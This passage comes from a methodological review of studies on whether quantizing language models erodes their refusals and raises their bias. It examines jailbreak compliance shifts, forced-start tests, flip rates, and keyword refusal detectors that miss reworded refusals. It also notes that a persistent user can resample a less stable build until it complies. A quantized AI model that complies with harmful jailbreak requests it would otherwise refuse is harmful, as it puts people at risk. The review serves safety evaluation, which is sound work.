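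Merging all the tests into one is a poor solution. Kaya also pooled the three models' forced-start results, which gave 112 changed labels in one direction and 138 in the other ($p$ = 0.11). The pooled sample was three times as large, but only Qwen2.5-3B had shifted towards compliance, and including the other two models diluted that shift.

### Fresh prompts

Kaya first tested a development set of 200 jailbreak prompts, then ran the confirmatory test on 400 others of the same kind. The table shows the change in the default 4-bit builds' compliance on each set, with 95% intervals.

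| Model | 200 development prompts | 400 held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 (−1.5 to +11.5) | −2.3 (−6.5 to +2.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.5 (−20.5 to −8.5) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.0 (+5.0 to +15.0) | +3.8 (+0.2 to +7.5) |

On the development set, four of Qwen3-4B's labels changed towards refusal and 24 towards compliance. The p-value was 0.00018, which would have remained significant after a Holm correction for all six builds tested there. On the held-out set, the shift was less than half as large and was not significant after correction.

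Holm's method corrects the p-value but not the estimated shift, and an estimate that stands out is likely to be too large. When 28 of 200 labels change, a significant result requires at least 20 changes in one direction and at most 8 in the other, which is a shift of at least 6 points. If Qwen3-4B's true shift is about 3.8 points, any significant result from such a test overstates it by more than half. A researcher who publishes only the significant results of small tests will therefore publish exaggerated shifts.

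Llama-3.2-3B's shift also shrank on the held-out prompts, but it remained statistically significant. There, 54 labels changed towards refusal and 13 towards compliance ($p$ = 0.00000045), in the direction that Kaya had predicted. Shifts don't always shrink on new prompts. The same model's MXFP4 build went from −11.0 points on the development set to −16.0 on the held-out set.

### Reworded prompts

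The formulas so far assume that prompts are independent, but many safety sets contain several versions of the same request, translated, reworded or wrapped in different jailbreaks. A set might have 40 requests in five wordings each. If a build's label always changes for all five wordings of a request or for none, the 200 prompts provide no more information than 40 would, and the true standard error is more than twice what the formula gives.

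The remedy is to treat each request with all its versions as a cluster. Miller gives the standard error for a paired comparison, where $d_i$ is the difference in score on prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ is the shift:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cluster}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Differences that point the same way within a cluster pile up before squaring and increase the error, while differences that point opposite ways cancel.

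Miller also measured the effect of clustering on real scores of single models. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in many languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions give about the same precision as 700 independent ones. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error tripled. Clustering may have less effect on a paired comparison, which already removes the difficulty that the two models share.

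A bootstrap should resample whole requests rather than single wordings. Kaya did this for SORRY-Bench, which includes rewritten versions of its questions, by resampling its 120 questions. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build still complied 5.0 points less often (2.2 to 7.8). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows the same rule for paraphrases and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that uses only decades-old methods for paired, clustered and corrected comparisons.

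### "No significant change" is not "no change"

A large p-value may mean that a build hasn't changed, or that the test was too small to tell. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports paired tests of quantized models on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. Between the 8-bit and 3-bit builds of a 7B model, 7 results changed one way and 8 the other, which gives $p$ = 1.000. The paired formula gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +13 points for the difference, so despite the p-value, the test is too small to show that the two builds perform equally well.

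To claim that nothing important has changed, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest shift in either direction that would not matter, then tests at the 5% level whether the data rule out a shift above the margin and, also at the 5% level, a shift below its negative. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between the negative of the margin and the margin.

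Kaya's equivalence margin is ±5 points. In the forced-start test, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B had a shift of 0.0 with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0, and Qwen3-4B's interval ran from −3.6 to +0.4, so both builds count as equivalent to their originals. With Kaya's own labels, which cover only part of the replies, Llama's estimated shift was only +0.7, but its interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to establish equivalence.

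Showing equivalence, meaning that any shift in the refusal rate is smaller than a chosen margin, takes at least as many prompts as detecting a shift the size of that margin. If 18% of labels change and the true shift is zero, an equivalence test with a margin of ±5 points needs about 620 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. With 100 prompts and the same share of changed labels, the test cannot pass, because even an observed shift of exactly zero would have a 90% interval of about ±7 points.

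The margin is a judgement about how large a change matters and has no statistical justification. Without a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 1.6% to 4.3% at 4 bits. The increase is significant after correction, with 17 labels changing to compliance and 2 changing away from it. The 4-bit build complied more than two and a half times as often, yet the increase of 2.7 points is within a ±5-point margin, so that margin is much too wide for a model that rarely complies.

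Another approach is to compare a build with the unmodified model's own variation between samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) does this for text quality by sampling the original model twice for each prompt. The original's repeat samples and NF4, a common 4-bit format, were equivalent to the original within ±0.3 on the paper's quality scale, but three other optimizations were not.

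### Kadadekar's ten-point rule

Kadadekar gives no intervals for the ten builds whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while their text quality held or nearly held. Every fall corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 220, which matches the prompt count in Banterhearts' report.

The paper gives only the net number of lost refusals for each build, which isn't enough to calculate an exact interval. The interval is narrowest if every changed label went from refusal to compliance. It is more realistic to assume that some prompts moved the other way, and ten of 220 would be in line with Kaya's two significant shifts. The table applies both assumptions to the six smallest falls in refusals.

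| Build | Fall in refusals | 95% interval, all changes one way | 95% interval, ten the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | 11.4 | 7.2 to 15.6 | 5.6 to 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 12.3 | 7.9 to 16.6 | 6.4 to 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 12.3 | 7.9 to 16.6 | 6.4 to 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | 13.6 | 9.1 to 18.2 | 7.6 to 19.7 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 15.9 | 11.1 to 20.7 | 9.6 to 22.2 |
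| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 20.9 | 15.5 to 26.3 | 14.2 to 27.6 |

The falls of 20.9 to 68.2 points in five builds are far too large to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. The four smallest falls are probably real too, since all their intervals exclude zero. But none of those four is securely above 10 points, even on the most favourable assumption, and the AWQ build of Mistral-7B is borderline. Another 220 prompts of the same kind could well move some of them across the 10-point threshold.

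Kadadekar wrongly names the GPTQ build of Mistral-7B as the only one within 2 points of the cut-off. That build is 2.27 points away, as is the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-7B. The only build within 2 points is the Q2_K build of Mistral-7B, at 1.36 points. Kadadekar later calls this build marginal but gives its margin as 2.27 points. A 2-point band is also too narrow, because the sampling error is at least 4 points in each direction.

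Adding prompts improves precision only slowly. Showing that a true fall of 12 points exceeds 10 requires detecting a 2-point difference, which takes more than 3,500 prompts if a fifth of the labels change. It makes more sense to report the fall with its uncertainty interval than to classify builds as dangerous or safe using a fixed threshold.

Reassuring results also depend on how many labels changed. The largest change the judge found in a Q4_K_M build, 2.73 points, is a net change of 6 prompts out of 220. If only those 6 labels changed, the 90% interval ends at 4.5 points, and the build passes Kaya's ±5-point test. If 22 labels changed, it ends at 6.2 points, and the build fails. Kadadekar acknowledges that the paper doesn't include a formal equivalence test for every build, and readers can't run one either without the number of changed labels.

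## Do changed answers on individual prompts show damage?

A quantized model often answers many prompts differently from the original while its overall score barely changes. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this and called the changed answers "flips". *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports that the 2024 study found 5–16% of answers flipped while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

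Changed answers on individual prompts are weak evidence of damage on their own, because labels change almost as often between two runs of the same unquantized model. Several later studies nevertheless treat such changes as hidden damage. The changes are stronger evidence if there are more of them than a harmless disturbance produces, if most of them go in one direction, or if they cluster in one group of prompts or users.

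### How one token rewrites a reply

Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the most probable next token, however narrow its lead. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 41% as the first word of its reply and "Sure" 40%. It writes "I" and goes on to complete the sentence "I can't help with that." If rounding lowers the probability of "I" by one point and raises that of "Sure" by one point, the model writes "Sure" instead. Each later token depends on the words already written, so the rest of the reply continues from "Sure".

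A long reply contains hundreds of token choices, and one near-tie is enough to change the wording that follows. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that most of the quantized builds it tested departed from the original model's wording less than a quarter of the way into a reply.

A simple model predicts which decisions will change. Let $m$ be the margin by which the original prefers one answer to another, and suppose that quantization adds random noise with a typical size of $\sigma$. Then

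$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with no margin flips half the time, one with a margin of $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of $2\sigma$ only 2%.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on reward models, which score the quality of replies. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the flips had an original margin below $2\sigma$. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, so it is only an approximation. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) gives similar evidence from two models that fill in many tokens at once. Among tokens with an original margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other.

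If the noise has no preferred direction and about as many prompts lie just on one side of the decision boundary as on the other, the flips cancel out. *The Vulnerability Window* tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, for example. The 4-bit build differed from the original on 6.37% of decisions, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, and its accuracy was 0.07 points higher.

### A build that has hardly changed

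The prediction error of Kaya's 8-bit null builds is within 0.002 nats per token of the originals'. To check that the software itself added no differences, Kaya regenerated 100 forced-start replies with the original Qwen2.5-3B and 100 with the original Llama-3.2-3B, and each one matched the earlier reply exactly.

Here are the results on the 562 forced-start requests. The sampled runs in the last two rows did not include Qwen3-4B.

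| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels changed at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift in compliance at 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Labels changed at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Shift in compliance at 4 bits | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Labels that differ between two sampled runs of the original | 15.1% | 18.9% | |
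| Labels that differ between sampled runs of the original and the 4-bit build | 18.1% | 19.4% | |

The 8-bit builds produced different text for most prompts and changed up to a tenth of the labels, but none of the three shifts was significant. The closest to significance in Kaya's study was the 8-bit llama.cpp copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than its original (*p* = 0.027 before correction, 0.11 after).

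At 4 bits, about twice as many labels changed, and the number of changes poorly predicted the shift in compliance rate. Almost the same share of labels changed for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but only Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate shifted. In Kaya's tests of the Q4_K_M builds of these models, 15.8% of labels changed for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, but neither build's compliance rate shifted significantly.

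Kaya's set-up reproduced its own replies, but not every set-up does. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran each prompt five times under greedy decoding on a GPU with vLLM. Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%. Larsen suspects tiny differences in the GPU's arithmetic when it processes many prompts at once. In a set-up like this, some labels will differ between a build and its original even if their weights are the same, so a tester should rerun the original before attributing any changes to rounding.

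### Two runs of the same model

Most chat programs sample instead of decoding greedily. They pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after some adjustment. For the last two rows of the table, Kaya sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Replacing one of the two original runs with a 4-bit run raised the disagreement by 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval −0.7 to +6.8) and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B (−3.2 to +4.1). So someone who saw two differing sets of labels could hardly tell whether quantization was involved.

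Larsen measured this instability on a larger scale, without comparing any quantized builds. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests under 20 settings each, made up of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. At a temperature of 0 the figure was 5–12% across five replies, and at a temperature of 1 it was 13–24%. (Some of these changes came from the judge, which did not always give identical replies the same label.)

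Part of the instability comes from the middle label, partial compliance. Average instability across the four models was 24.9% with three labels, but it fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label.

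Larsen's figures, which are only slightly higher than Kaya's, measure something different. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if any of 20 replies differs from the others, whereas Kaya compares two replies. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, two replies will get different labels 9.5% of the time, but 20 replies will include at least one disagreement 64% of the time. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many replies were compared for each prompt.

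The same caution applies to Prasad and Pal's results. Their measure of unstable decisions, the DFR (presumably "decision flip rate"), reached 53.0% in vulnerable models at a temperature of 1. Average attack success rates changed only modestly with temperature, so decisions can be very unstable without changing the overall rate much.

### What the excess consists of

Suppose that the original complies with a certain prompt with probability $p$ when it samples, and the build with probability $q$. Two runs of the original then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A run of the original and a run of the build disagree if one complies and the other doesn't:

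$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Subtracting the disagreement between two original runs leaves the excess:

$$\text{excess} = \big[q(1-q) - p(1-p)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The bracket is the build's variance minus the original's. The variance is 0 for a prompt that always gets the same label and peaks at 0.25 when the model complies half the time. A positive bracket means the build is less predictable than the original on that prompt. The last term measures how far the probability of compliance has moved, in either direction.

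Kaya estimated the variances from three sampled runs of each model and averaged them over all 562 prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average was 0.091 for the original and 0.101 for the 4-bit build. The interval for the difference (−0.005 to +0.024) includes zero, so there is no sign that quantization made Llama's labels less stable. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose from 0.075 to 0.103, and the interval for the increase (0.013 to 0.043) excludes zero. That 2.8-point increase would account for nearly all of the 3.0-point excess in disagreement. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B therefore complies more often than its original after a forced start, and its individual decisions are less stable.

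Less stable decisions can matter even when the average compliance rate stays the same, because a user can send the same request again. Suppose a model complies with one request half the time and always refuses another. If it instead complied with each a quarter of the time, its average compliance would be the same, but a persistent user could get an answer to either request.

The formula also shows why counting changed labels is a poor way to detect a shift. If a build became 6 points more likely to comply with every prompt, the last term would add only 0.36 points to the disagreement. The bracket could increase the disagreement by more than that or reduce it, depending on the starting probabilities. A tester interested in the compliance rate should compare the rates before and after, using the directions of the changes as McNemar's test does.

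Some excesses are so large that they don't need such careful checking. Xu and colleagues repeated part of their key-value cache experiment with sampling instead of greedy decoding, on four models at the low bit widths where they had tested whether refusals collapsed. In all 12 sampled runs, the flip rates stayed within 5 percentage points of the greedy results. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing at 4 bits in every run, while Qwen2.5-7B's refusals collapsed at the same bit width. If ordinary instability had caused that collapse, Llama should have shown a similar one.

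The null can also be measured without an 8-bit build. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports each effect of quantization as the excess over the flips caused by changing the software engine, restarting it or batching prompts differently.

### Counting only answers that could get worse

Reports of flips often count only the prompts that the original model handled well and the quantized build got wrong. This count cannot be negative, and it will usually be above zero even if quantization did no damage.

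Kaya's forced-start results for Llama-3.2-3B show how misleading it can be to count only the safe replies that became harmful. The 4-bit build complied with 52 of the 390 requests that the original did not comply with, so 13% of the safe replies became harmful. But it did not comply with 52 of the 172 requests that the original complied with, so 30% of the harmful replies became safe. Both models therefore complied with 172 of the 562 requests, and the net shift was zero. By the same one-way count, the 8-bit null build turned about 6% of the safe replies into harmful ones.

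The underlying problem is regression to the mean. Prompts selected for a perfect score include some on which the model was lucky, so scores on the selected prompts tend to fall when the model is run again. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to a question 5% of the time. Five runs have a 77% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the question counts as unbiased. Five more runs of the same model have a 23% chance of containing at least one, and the question would then seem to have become biased.

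Rath and Maliakkal selected their questions this way. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which of them did something, but gives too little information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.3. The table covers the questions that never got a stereotyped answer from the original model, and shows the share that got at least one from the quantized build.

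| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

Rath and Maliakkal did not rerun the original models, but the 8-bit column is a fair substitute. It suggests that luck in the five original runs explains less than one percentage point. Luck had little effect because the original models nearly always gave either no stereotyped answers to a question or five out of five. The increases at 3 bits are far too large for this kind of luck to explain.

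They are still one-sided, though. Rounding at 3 bits disturbs the model much more than rounding at 8, so it should produce more changes in both directions, and a selection of initially unbiased questions shows only one of them. Rath and Maliakkal mention the other direction in a single sentence. Among questions that the originals did stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. (They describe these as questions with five stereotyped answers out of five, but the share would then have started at 100%, so the figure must cover a wider group.)

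Averaged over the three models, new stereotyped answers to the initially unbiased questions add about 10.9 percentage points to the overall share, and the fall among the remaining questions takes away about 4.3. The net rise of 6.6 points, calculated from the paper's own figures, agrees well with the increase from 17.5% to 24.2% that Rath and Maliakkal report. The 3-bit builds did give more stereotyped answers, but the one-sided count leaves out a reverse change that cancelled about two fifths of the 10.9-point increase.

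One of the paper's larger effects probably has the wrong sign. Rath and Maliakkal selected the questions on which an original model had given at least one stereotyped answer, and they report an average effect size of 0.742 at 3 bits as "amplification". Their measure, Cohen's *h*, compares two proportions. A fall from 95.8% to 70.6% gives an *h* of 0.73, so the reported amplification is almost certainly that fall.

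They also argue that ordinary quality checks would miss the new biases. This is plausible at 4 bits for Mistral, whose perplexity rose by only 2.8%. But at 3 bits, perplexity rose by 10% for Mistral, 28% for Qwen and 83% for Phi, and few testers would overlook the last two.

### Flat totals and uneven groups

Hua and colleagues make the strongest case that flipped answers matter. They compared ten chat models with 50 quantized builds on 13 bias datasets containing more than 85,000 questions in total. Even where the total bias score had not changed significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on BBQ and a word-association test, and 21% flipped on FMT10K.

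They report changes in both directions, which were about equally common overall. They did not rerun the originals. Their 8-bit builds could have served as nulls, but in the main comparison of bit widths they counted significant changes in total scores rather than individual flips. It is therefore unclear how much of the 21% a harmless disturbance would have produced.

Small differences between the models can also grow during an FMT10K conversation. Each item has five turns, and only the last reply is scored. By then the quantized model has written four earlier replies, any of which may differ from the original's, so the two models may be continuing different conversations. The labels are uncertain too, because they come from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When a person checked 100 of the changes it had found on other datasets, only 64 were real.

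The flips on multiple-choice datasets don't have these problems, because Hua and colleagues read the models' preferences directly from the probabilities of the options. The flips mostly occurred where the original model was unsure. On BBQ, 21% of the original's least certain answers changed, compared with 6% of its most certain ones. On a dataset where the models were almost completely certain, fewer than 1% changed. When Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped. The margin formula predicts this pattern for noise with no preferred direction.

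Their tests of total scores are better evidence of real change. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the changes in total scores were significant, some towards more bias and some towards less. The rate was about 2% for 8-bit builds and 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. So some 4-bit builds became more or less biased on particular datasets, and averaging over all of them would have hidden these changes.

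The total can also stay flat when harm to one group offsets an improvement for another. Hua and colleagues report that biased answers about men became 18.6 points more common in a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while those about short people became 14.1 points less common in a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-14B. They describe this as a contrast within one model, but the figures come from two different models.

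The result for men is still real. On 732 BBQ questions, about 211 answers became biased and 75 became unbiased, a split far too uneven for chance. But the same build's rate of biased answers about women rose by almost as much, 17.0 points on 1,664 questions. The build became more biased on gender questions in general, with little sign that bias increased more for one sex than the other.

Many of the other group results are much weaker, because the tables list only the most extreme groups and some of these are tiny. One 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B appears to have become 28.6 points less biased about pansexual people, but this result rests on only 32 questions. Answers to 13 of them changed, 11 in one direction and 2 in the other. With 50 builds and many groups, a few splits like that will occur by chance. Another build's answers about Asian people apparently became 100 points more biased,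 with an interval from 100 to 100. The table lists 60 questions for this group, but the flip rates of all four single builds shown are multiples of one third, which suggests that each comparison used only three answers.

A tester who suspects that quantization harms a particular group should name the group before looking at the results, or confirm the finding on new questions about the same group.

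## How much of a refusal shift can the detector produce?

A keyword detector can produce a shift of more than ten points even if the quantized build refuses as often as the original. This happens when the build words its refusals differently and the detector misses more of them. Significance tests can't catch this error because they treat every label as correct. Judges make mistakes too, although in the best-documented case they seem to have understated a real shift rather than created a false one.

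### Constant errors and changing errors

Two numbers describe a refusal detector. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of all other replies that it correctly labels as something else. If a model truly refuses a share $\pi$ of the prompts, the detector reports on average

$$\text{observed rate} = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

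The first term counts the refusals that the detector catches, and the second counts its false alarms. If both numbers are the same for the original and the build, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$\text{observed shift} = (Se + Sp - 1) \times \text{true shift}$$

The factor in brackets is less than 1 for any imperfect detector, so constant error rates can shrink a shift but can't create one. A detector with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity would turn a real fall of 10 points into an apparent fall of 5.5.

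An error that differs between the two models is much worse. In this invented example, both models refuse 90% of the prompts, but the detector recognizes fewer of the build's refusals:

| | Original | Build |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Refusals caught | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| False alarms | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Observed refusal rate | 88.4% | 76.7% |

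The observed refusal rate falls by 11.7 points even though the model's safety has not changed. Adding prompts would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not correct the error.

When a model refuses 90% of prompts, each point of lost sensitivity lowers the observed rate by 0.9 points, while each point of lost specificity raises it by only 0.1. On harmless prompts, where refusals are rare, specificity matters more. A detector that looks for "I cannot" would count "I cannot recommend this recipe enough" as a refusal.

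### Reading a sample from each build

Solving the first formula for $\pi$ corrects the rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed rate} - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Correcting with each model's own sensitivity gives a refusal rate of 90% for both. If the tester had measured the detector's accuracy only on the original, the corrected rate for the quantized build would be 77.8%, and the false fall would grow from 11.7 points to 12.2. The tester therefore needs labelled replies from each build to measure the detector's accuracy on it.

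It is easier to sort the replies by the detector's label and have a person read some from each group without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the two models above answer 1,000 prompts, and the person reads 50 of the replies that the detector did not label as refusals.

| | Original | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled as refusals | 884 | 767 |
| Other replies | 116 | 233 |
| Refusals among 50 of the other replies | 8 | 29 |
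| Estimated refusals among all the other replies | 19 | 135 |
| Corrected refusal rate | 90.3% | 90.2% |

The false fall disappears, though the last row assumes that the replies labelled as refusals really are refusals. Reading only 50 replies per model adds a standard error of about 1.7 points to the shift. The person also has to check the replies labelled as refusals, which are the larger group. Even if all 50 replies read from that group are refusals, up to 7% of the group could still be something else, which is 5 or 6 points of the refusal rate, so it helps to read more replies from this group.

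### New wordings

Banterhearts' detector, which also supplied Kadadekar's text-pattern labels, checks for about 15 patterns. The appendices to *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an earlier synthesis of the same project's safety tests, list some of them, such as "I cannot", "I will not" and "As an AI". If a model ignores a harmful request and talks about good security habits instead, the detector counts the reply as compliance.

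Later data from the Banterhearts project suggest that the detector's errors differ between builds. That would undermine the argument in the project's earlier *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), which concedes that its detectors are imperfect but says that they are "consistent across conditions" and that a comparison requires nothing more.

Some models start their refusals differently after quantization. According to Banterhearts, the most common opening in Llama-3.2-1B's refusals changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that" in the GPTQ build and "I can't provide instructions" in the AWQ build. These statistics seem to include only the refusals that the detector recognized, so any wording it missed would not appear in them.

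Across the 45 quantized builds, Kadadekar found a correlation of −0.78 between the change in refusal rate and the change in the share of refusals with a unique opening. Builds that lost more refusals tended to have larger increases in this share. Banterhearts interprets this as evidence that quantization makes the model comply by breaking up a learned refusal formula. But a detector that misses unfamiliar wordings would produce the same correlation even if the model complied no more often.

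Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. If a build has only a handful of recognized refusals, most of their openings will be unique because there are few refusals to share them. In phi-2's GPTQ build, the detector recognized 7 refusals among 220 replies, and the share of unique openings rose by 93 points. A few extreme builds also strongly influence the correlation. In an earlier set of 41 builds, Banterhearts found a correlation of −0.81, but only −0.43 using the builds' ranks instead of their values.

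The clearest sign of missed refusals is the gap between the detector's refusal rate and a judge's. The largest gap Kadadekar reports is 65.45 points, for the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, although Banterhearts' rates for that build (22.3% by text patterns and 92.7% by the judge) give a gap of 70.4 points. The 8-bit copy that served as the original has a gap of 67.7 points, so quantization to 4 bits did not cause the problem. Mistral often hedges its refusals with openings such as "I must clarify that I", and the patterns miss most of these refusals at every precision.

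Changes in wording can also make the refusal rate appear to rise. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate, measured by text patterns, rose from 76.4% to 95.0% in its Q3_K_S build, which Banterhearts attributes to a degraded model that refuses everything. But both models refused 100% of the prompts according to the judge's labels, so the build may have just phrased more of its refusals in ways that the patterns match.

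### A warning score based on openings

Kadadekar's warning score, the Refusal Template Stability Index, uses four measurements of a build's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, the overall variety of openings (their entropy), and the average length. For each measurement $i$, Kadadekar takes the absolute change from the original and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The index is the weighted sum of the four results $\phi_i$:

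$$\text{index} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is proportional to how strongly measurement $i$ correlates with the loss of refusals. An index below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build, for example, has an index of 0.43, which is high risk. The share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

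Kadadekar fitted the index to the same 45 builds that it rates, then checked it by leaving out one build at a time, recalculating the weights and the rescaling from the other 44, and scoring the omitted build. The index still flagged all ten suspect builds. However, the choice of measurements and the cut-offs stayed the same throughout, so this check doesn't show how the index would perform on new models.

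A simpler score might do almost as well. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten builds and classed just as many as low-risk. It missed Mistral-7B's Q2_K build, whose refusal rate fell by only 8.4 points according to the judge's labels.

A more basic problem is that Kadadekar used text patterns to decide which builds had lost refusals. If a build still refuses but in different words, the index can rise while the measured refusal rate falls, and the index will seem to have predicted a real danger. The index can help flag builds whose replies someone should read, but it can't show whether the model has become less safe.

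### Which detector found the ten suspect builds?

Kadadekar describes the labels from the judge, Gemma 3 12B, as the primary safety labels, but the table of suspect builds uses text patterns to measure falls in refusal. This is why that table lists a fall of 13.64 points for Llama-3.2-1B's Q3_K_S build, even though a second table lists 8.18 points as the largest change in any Q3_K_S build by the judge's labels.

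Banterhearts' report lists refusal rates measured by text patterns and by the judge's labels. For the Q3_K_S build, the rate fell from 93.6% to 80.0% by text patterns, which matches the 13.64 points, and from 100.0% to 96.4% by the judge's labels. The maximum of 8.18 points comes from a different model, phi-2, whose rate rose from 70.0% to 78.2%.

The other falls also match the text-pattern rates wherever Banterhearts lists them. The table shows all ten, with the judge's figures beside them. The last column is the text-pattern rate divided by the judge's rate. If the judge is right and the patterns raise no false alarms, this ratio is the detector's sensitivity.

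| Build | Fall by text patterns | Fall by the judge | Share of the judge's refusals matched by patterns (original → build) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 68.2 | 44.3 | 94% → 46% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 61.8 | 37.4 | 94% → 51% |
| phi-2, GPTQ | 55.5 | 28.1 | 84% → 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 22.7 | 76% → 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 20.9 | 21.8 | 76% → 71% |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 15.9 | not listed | |
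| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | 13.6 | 3.6 | 94% → 83% |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 12.3 | not listed | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 12.3 | 3.7 | 93% → 84% |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | 11.4 | 8.4 | 26% → 15% |

In all eight builds with figures from both sources, the detector's patterns matched a smaller share of the judge's refusals than in the original model, so the detector's error changed with quantization, as in the invented example. By the judge's labels, five builds stay above the 10-point threshold and all three GGUF builds drop below it. We can't classify the two remaining Mistral builds, because a detector that recognizes only about a quarter of a model's refusals before quantization can't show whether a fall of 12 or 16 points is real.

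Mistral's Q2_K build shows how much of a measured fall in refusals can come from wording. The detector measured a fall of 11.4 points, and the judge measured 8.4. If the detector's patterns had kept matching 26% of the judge's refusals, the detector would have measured a fall of about 2 points. The other 9 points came from the patterns matching a smaller share of those refusals.

The large falls in refusal rate in AWQ and GPTQ builds are harder to dismiss. Different judges seem to have labelled the original Llama models and their AWQ and GPTQ copies, which could create an apparent fall, just as a change of wording could. But Gemma 3 12B labelled all versions of phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. By its labels, the refusal rate fell by 28.1 points for phi-2 GPTQ (55.5 by text patterns), 29.5 for Qwen GPTQ (47.7) and 16.4 for Qwen AWQ (24.5). The text-pattern detector therefore exaggerated these falls,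 but at least half of each remains when a single judge labels every version.

A fair comparison between formats needs the same detector for both. Kadadekar's reassuring figure for Q4_K_M builds, a change of at most 2.73 points, comes from the judge, while the alarming figures for individual AWQ and GPTQ builds come from text patterns. The Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.0 points by text patterns, right at the threshold, but none by the judge's labels. The formats still differ widely when the judge labels both, with falls of 16 to 44 points in the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds of the four smaller models.

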